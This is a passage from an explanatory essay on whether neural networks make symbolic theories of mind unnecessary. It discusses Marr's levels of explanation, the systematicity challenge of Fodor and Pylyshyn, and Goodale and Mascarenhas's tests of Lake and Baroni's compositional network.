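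A language model can adjust as soon as it reads about the phone, because the context changes the activation at "lose". This is probably its biggest advantage, but the adjustment lasts only while the text stays in context. Retraining can make it permanent, at the risk of changing related concepts too. Gradient symbols should carry a similar risk, since a change to "lose" also affects words with nearby vectors, such as "leak". A world model would need a state that records who knows the code, and would have to learn this new kind of state if its training never required one.

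Anyone can read `not tell(Carl)` and see the exclusion, whereas finding it in a network takes probes and causal interventions. But reading the rule doesn't reveal that `loses` has the wrong definition. Checking that requires examining the network or the data behind the name.

### Are symbolic theories still needed?

All five designs borrow ideas from theories of the human mind, and Griffiths and colleagues ask what symbols still contribute to those theories. They use David Marr's three levels of explanation. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry them out. For example, you can explain bird flight by describing how wings produce lift or by describing feathers and muscles.

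They keep symbols at the computational level, partly because networks show human-like abilities only after training on data from symbolic systems. At the algorithmic level, they think other traditional evidence for symbols, besides systematic behaviour, has also lost its force. People constantly produce new sentences, but about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 wrote had a syntactic structure that didn't occur in its training data. People learn from few examples, but networks can too if they are first trained on many related tasks.

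*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) argues that even a network that behaves systematically wouldn't meet the challenge, because Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an explanation of why minds are always systematic. If a language had only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, a lookup table containing all four would behave perfectly, but it wouldn't explain why every speaker knows all four rather than just three. A theory in which the sentences are built from the parts a, b and R does explain it.

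Goodale and Mascarenhas also tested the network from Lake and Baroni's 2023 study, which Griffiths and colleagues cite as evidence. The network learns made-up words for colours and for operations on them, such as repeating a colour three times. They gave it 100 new commands and varied which word stood for which colour. It always got 51 of the commands right, sometimes got 24 right and never got the other 25 right. On one command, when the examples came in a fixed order, it was right 62% of the time if the new colour was green but only 16% if it was yellow. It could learn a word for repeating something two to eight times, as in its training, but not for repeating it one time or nine times.

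These results are evidence against the claim that this network is systematic, but they are weaker evidence about larger models. Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't test people on the new commands. They expect people to do better, which seems likely, at least for commands to repeat something nine times.

The argument about explanation applies to networks of any size, but it isn't decisive. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that you could build a symbol system that represents aRb but not bRa by adding a rule against bRa, so symbolic theories predict systematic minds only "by default". A defender of networks could try to show that training also produces reusable parts by default. McCoy and colleagues found such parts in several kinds of network, which is a start, but their experiments don't explain why training produces them.

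The implications of such an explanation depend on what you take symbols to be. McGrath, Pavlick and Feiman distinguish two ways to understand the properties that people associate with a language of thought. If the properties are constitutive, any network that has them has a language of thought. If they are only diagnostic, like the symptoms of a disease, an underlying cause has to explain why they occur together, and a network could have them for a different reason. A network that reliably kept track of Ana, Ben, Carl and Dana in any arrangement might already have a language of thought on the first view, but on the second you would still have to find out how it kept track of them.
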